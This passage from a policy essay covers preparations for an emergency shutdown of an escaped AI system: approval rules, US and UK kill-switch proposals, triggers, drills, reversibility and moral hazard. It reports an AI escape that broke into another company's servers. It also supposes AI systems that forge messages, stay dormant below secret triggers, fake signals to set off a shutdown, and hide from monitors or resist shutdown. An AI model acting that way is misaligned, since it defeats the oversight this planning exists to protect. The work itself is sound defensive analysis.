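If approval had to be unanimous, the government would fail to act against two out of every three real threats. In the running example with *e* = 0.5, acting on a false alarm adds 200 to the expected loss. Failing to act against a real threat adds 300 on average, because the full measure would have prevented an expected loss of 500 at a cost of 200. If the only alternative is to wait, requiring three approvals minimizes the expected loss at *p* = 0.3, and requiring two minimizes it at *p* = 0.8.

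The time approvals take matters as much as the number required. If efficacy falls by 0.05 a day and *p* is 0.8, a second approval is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about seven hours. A government that wants two approvals therefore needs deputies who can act when an official is asleep or out of reach.

The table also assumes that the officials make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same altered logs, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of acting on a false alarm will be 10% whether the rule requires one approval or five. A second approval, like a second report, adds little unless it is based on different evidence.

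Different measures need different rules about who may act. Many governments and companies might be able to release counter-AI software, and any country with suitable nuclear weapons could set off an electromagnetic pulse, so the main danger with these measures is that someone acts alone. Refusal is the main danger in disconnecting the internet's physical links, because that would need nearly unanimous international agreement. Countries could try to agree not to release the software or set off a pulse unilaterally, and promise in advance to cooperate on disconnecting the internet.

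### How other countries might react

In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they realized the rocket was harmless.

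A government planning a drastic measure against an AI system would face the same difficulty, because a warning helps only if it reaches the people watching the screens. The measure might also cut the networks that would carry the warning, and a capable AI might forge messages on them. Governments would need a channel that does not depend on the internet and a way to prove who is speaking. They would also have to be willing to admit that an AI system had escaped, even if this was embarrassing, because otherwise their rivals would have to guess the reason for the shutdown.

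Some strategists would use the fear of such measures to prevent a dangerous race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seemed close to building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert interference, then move on to cyberattacks and later to physical attacks on data centers. Countries that expected this would have less reason to race.

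The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that no country will start a nuclear war if it is sure to be destroyed in return. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned this comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A country that retaliates for a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened, but under the AI proposal it would have to strike before the danger appeared, based on what it believed about a rival's research. Jason Ross Arnold makes the related point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that countries might miss a real breakthrough, or attack because they had misread the signs.

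Sabotage has the same two unknowns as any other last resort: whether the rival is really close, and whether an attack would do more than delay a project that has copies of its work elsewhere. Several countries could also act alone, so the unilateralist's curse applies. The proposal might still do some good if the threat of sabotage persuaded countries to accept inspections, which would make mistaken attacks less likely. Without inspections, the proposal would add a second way for a mistaken estimate to cause a disaster.

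### The American shutdown bill

Within a country, the law determines who may give the order. In the United States, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the official record lists as introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that they announced it days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped, but the draft is dated July 13, more than a week before the disclosure.

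The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. After determining that a serious incident had occurred, the homeland security secretary could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement.

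A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the government did not reply within five days, that would count as a refusal, and the company could also go to a federal appeals court. Requiring the company to obey before the dispute is settled is reasonable here because the steps the bill names are reversible. The company would even have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The same procedure would be much harder to defend for an irreversible measure.

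The government could impose a penalty of up to $20 million a day for disobeying, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company with revenue of more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it. The bill would also let the attorney general sue, but a lawsuit takes time.

The definition of an incident would sensibly let officials act before anyone dies. It covers an AI system interfering with a shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. But it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July escape began in a test. Lawyers could argue about whether models that had broken into another company's servers were still being tested. Congress could remove the doubt by making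 the exclusion end when a system leaves its test environment.

According to a statement of support published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The bill would close that gap, but only for systems that a covered company still controls. It would not help officials stop copies running on other people's machines, which would require the more disruptive measures further down the list of options. The bill was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

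### The British proposals

In the United Kingdom, the Labour politician Alex Sobel proposed a broader power in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A minister could receive the power to order the shutdown of a whole data center, or of AI systems running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would then have to report to Parliament within seven days. If the authorities closed premises or turned off systems themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

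Most of the amendment's practical value is in its rules on preparation. Data center operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, provide a secure channel for receiving it and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

Sobel told The Telegraph that "the gap between these threats and our preparedness is untenable", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, worked on the amendment with Sobel. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argued that a kill switch would help if people used British data centers for cyberattacks or developed a superintelligence in the country. Miotti also said the UK is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug", according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’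 to shut down rogue AI systems*.

The House of Commons finished with the bill on June 16. It voted down three amendments that day, none of them Sobel's, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat in the House of Lords, then proposed a similar power and called it a "vital safety net", ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports.

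Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* that the government rejected the idea in September on the grounds that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". This is a good objection to expecting one switch to stop every system, since companies based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models and a British order would not stop copies running abroad. It is a weaker objection to the amendment, which covers data centers in the UK, because a minister might still need to stop an attack coming from one British building.

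The government has been more open to narrower measures. It declined to back Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligence but said it was "exploring" targeted action, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on October 19 the government proposed its own amendment, meant to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith's UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) criticizes a new government clause that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Whatever its other faults, a power to inspect would help officials judge whether a threat is real, which a shutdown power does not.

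In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a different conclusion from the government about powers to intervene. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in the UK's protections, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt the deployment of an AI system. It notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and public experts disagree about whether a model is safe. Halting deployment is a much milder step than an emergency shutdown, because few people depend on a system that its developer has not yet released.

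The committee lists safeguards for irreversible release as another gap. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and no authority can recall them all, so a power to stop the release is useful only before the weights are published. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a major vote on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was due on November 24.

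### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is an observation that officials agree beforehand will lead to a particular action. Agreeing on it early saves time and makes it harder for people to change their standards under pressure. The RAND study by Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for an emergency response. It covers detecting a loss of control, escalating it to the right people and containing it. A trigger has to connect all three steps, because a company may see the first signs while only the government has the authority to order a wide shutdown.

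One trigger is not enough, because the actions differ so much in the harm they do. In the running example, the partial measure is better than waiting once *p* is above 0.1, while the full measure is best only when *p* is above 0.6 if *e* is 0.5. Officials could set an even lower trigger for waking people up and preserving evidence.

A trigger can fail because it is tied to the wrong measure. Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the UK and several other countries had signed vaccine contracts that would take effect when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The declaration depended on how widely the virus had spread rather than how severe it was, and the illness turned out to be mild for most people. Deirdre Hine's independent review of the British response (2010) highlighted the need for break clauses, which let a buyer cancel the rest of an order. Buying the vaccine was still defensible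 because the government could store it. If the trigger had led directly to an irreversible measure, the government would have had no chance to reconsider.

An AI system could also learn the trigger and stay just below it until it was ready. Officials would probably have to keep the exact levels secret, as with the limits for ending a shutdown, but the public could still know who has the authority and what kinds of evidence count.

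People may also ignore a trigger when the time comes. At the Macondo oil well, the science advisers had already agreed to depart from the plan when an admiral reminded officials what it said. A similar plan for AI should give someone the job of reading out what everyone agreed and asking what has changed since. Officials should be free to depart from the plan, but they should have to give a reason they did not know about when they wrote the plan.

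Automatic triggers suit local, reversible steps, such as disconnecting a single system that tries to copy itself. If a drastic measure were triggered automatically, one faulty sensor could set it off needlessly, as the faulty NORAD chip might have done if no one had checked its output. An AI system could also cause a shutdown deliberately by imitating the signal.

### Drills and tests

A drill can show how much of the available time people would use. At *p* = 0.8, the government in the running example could wait up to about a day before using the full measure. If a drill shows that an order takes 18 hours to reach all the network operators, investigators have only six hours left. Shortening the 18 hours might be easier than speeding up the investigation, and officials can work on it long before an escape.

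Coordination drills are probably a good place to start. In the small capability-planning pilot described earlier, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. Officials could practice with a company's emergency staff on a case where the company disagrees that there is an emergency, and with foreign governments on a case where the cause is unclear. A drill in which everyone already knows that the AI has escaped leaves out the hardest part, which is coordinating while people are unsure or disagree about what is happening.

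Engineers should test the cuts on single data centers and regions. They should also practice the restart, because equipment that nobody has switched off for years may not come back on.

Drills also carry risks. On January 13, 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had not prepared one. Drills for a last-resort measure should therefore use equipment that cannot carry out the real order, and the organizers should write a message cancelling the order before they start.

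### Making a measure easier to undo

Preparation can make part of an irreversible measure reversible. Suppose the full measure's loss of 200 is 50 at the start and 10 a day for the next 15 days. If investigators could recognize a false alarm after five days and engineers could restore everything at once, the loss from a false alarm would be 100 instead of 200. At *p* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, the expected loss would fall from 350 to 280, which is lower than for waiting but still higher than for the partial measure. At *p* = 0.8, it would fall only from 600 to 580. Making a measure reversible therefore helps most when the threat is doubtful.

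A shutdown order can include an expiry date, so that it lapses unless officials renew it. This protects the public from a shutdown that continues because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it. But an AI that is lying dormant could use a known expiry date to work out how long to wait. Officials could instead set a fixed date for a review and require evidence before they restore each part of the network.

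Preserving an AI system's weights involves a similar trade-off. Investigators can study the weights, and the developer can restart the system if the alarm was false, but someone might steal the weights, or another AI system might restart the preserved one. The safest arrangement is probably to keep a few copies in offline storage that requires two people to open.

The rest of the harm depends on whether the services that a shutdown would cut have backups. In July 2022, a faulty update at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, cut off more than 12 million customers. Debit payments failed across the country, and some people could not reach emergency services. Rogers' engineers had trouble finding the fault because their system for managing the network depended on that same network. In a deliberate shutdown, the people in charge of the restart would face the same problem unless they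 had set up separate communications.

Hospitals, water companies and payment systems could prepare to run without outside networks for a set number of days, and test whether they can. These preparations would also help in storms and ordinary failures, so the case for them does not depend on anyone's estimate of *p*. As more services rely on AI, they will also need a way to work without it if officials shut down only the AI. The American bill mentions moving such services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, but an earlier version would be a poor backup if it had the same fault.

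### Does readiness make an emergency more likely?

Preparing a last resort could make people less careful about avoiding the need for it. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because someone else will bear part of the cost. Officials could also be tempted to use a measure too soon because it is ready. Both worries come up in the debate about solar geoengineering.

Supporters of geoengineering research often argue that countries are cutting emissions too slowly, so a later generation may have to choose between a climate catastrophe and an untested way to cool the planet. They say geoengineering might then be the lesser evil, and research today would "arm the future" with it. Gardiner, whose narrow version of precaution came up earlier, criticized this argument in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010). He points out that the generation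 that would start the research is also helping to cause the emergency and could still do much to prevent it. He thinks the argument is suspiciously convenient for people who would rather not cut their emissions. If the present generation expects to leave its descendants with a terrible choice, it may owe them much more than a research program.

These objections are strong against replacing prevention with research, but weaker against doing both. The climate researchers David Keith, Edward Parson and Granger Morgan argued in *Research on Global Sun Block Needed Now* (2010) for studying the methods before a crisis could push governments into using them in ignorance. Jesse Reynolds, in *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation Concern* (2015), added that a somewhat weaker effort to cut emissions would not necessarily leave people worse off. That depends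 on how much the extra protection is worth, which could be very little for an untested remedy.

Experiments give only limited support to the fear of moral hazard. Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz (2016) studied more than 650 people in Germany. They told some of them about cooling the planet with particles, then let everyone spend money on carbon offsets. Those told about the technology did not spend less than the others, and if anything spent more. Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022) designed a game in which players could contribute to preventing a simulated disaster. Players kept contributing when geoengineering was available, although other players, acting as policymakers, expected them to contribute less.

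These results are hard to apply to AI companies. The participants were ordinary people spending small amounts, and perhaps the idea of spraying particles into the sky made climate change seem more serious to them. A company in a race has a direct financial reason to use any extra safety margin to move faster. It would also bear only a small part of the cost of a national shutdown, which makes this a clearer case of moral hazard than the climate one.

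Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, who supports the American bill, presents faster development as a benefit. He said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that developers who can shut down their systems will release them sooner and in higher-stakes markets. This argument is reasonable if the shutdown mechanisms work, but developers who move faster because of untested mechanisms may be worse off than if they had none.

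The running example shows how much extra risk-taking would cancel the benefit of readiness. Suppose that without the full measure the government would take the partial one, so that the average harm from each real escape would be 820. With the full measure ready and *e* = 0.5, the average would be 700. Readiness would then reduce total harm as long as it increased the number of real escapes by less than about 17%. If the government also used the full measure in one false alarm for every two real escapes, that margin would shrink to about 4%. If *e* were below 0.38, the full measure would cause more harm than the partial one even against a threat certain to be real, so having it ready could only do harm.

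This is a good reason to be selective about what to prepare. Backups, secure communications and the ability to shut down a single data center do little harm if officials use them too readily, and they are useful in other emergencies. An arsenal of pulse weapons for use against AI would be tempting to misuse, would alarm other countries and might not work, so the case for preparing it is much weaker. Counter-AI software falls in between, because people could study it on isolated networks, but someone might steal or release a finished version.

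A government can also limit the effect on companies. It could make developers pay part of the cost of any shutdown their systems cause, and refuse to count an untested emergency measure as a reason to relax safety rules. To reduce the temptation for officials, it could keep the means ready but strictly limit the authority to use them. Armed forces do this with nuclear weapons by locking them with codes that only a few people can release.

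### What to settle before an emergency

A government that has done this work should be able to answer the following questions in writing:

- **Authority:** Who can order each measure, who must agree, and who takes over if one of them is out of reach? How many hours may the approval take?
- **Evidence:** Which two or more independent sources would confirm an escape, and which of them could an AI system not falsify?
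- **Triggers:** What observation leads to a phone call, to the partial measure and to the full measure? Who last checked that the triggers fit current AI systems?
- **Estimates:** What are the defensible ranges for *p* and *e*, what are the break-even values, and who outside the team that designed the measure has reviewed them?
- **Order of use:** Which measures would make a later one impossible or warn the AI that it is coming?
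- **Law:** Which statute allows each step, can a company delay it by going to court, and what happens if the company refuses?
- **Other countries:** Who tells them, over what channel, and will the message reach the people who watch for attacks?
- **Drills:** How long did the last full rehearsal take, which parts failed, and what remains untested?
- **Essential services:** How many days can hospitals, water supplies and payments continue, and when did someone last test this?
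- **Ending the measure:** What evidence would justify restoring each service, who decides, and how will engineers communicate during the restart?
- **Prevention:** Who checks that companies are not taking more risks because the measure exists, and who pays if they do?
- **Records:** Where will officials write down their estimates and their reasons before they give the order?
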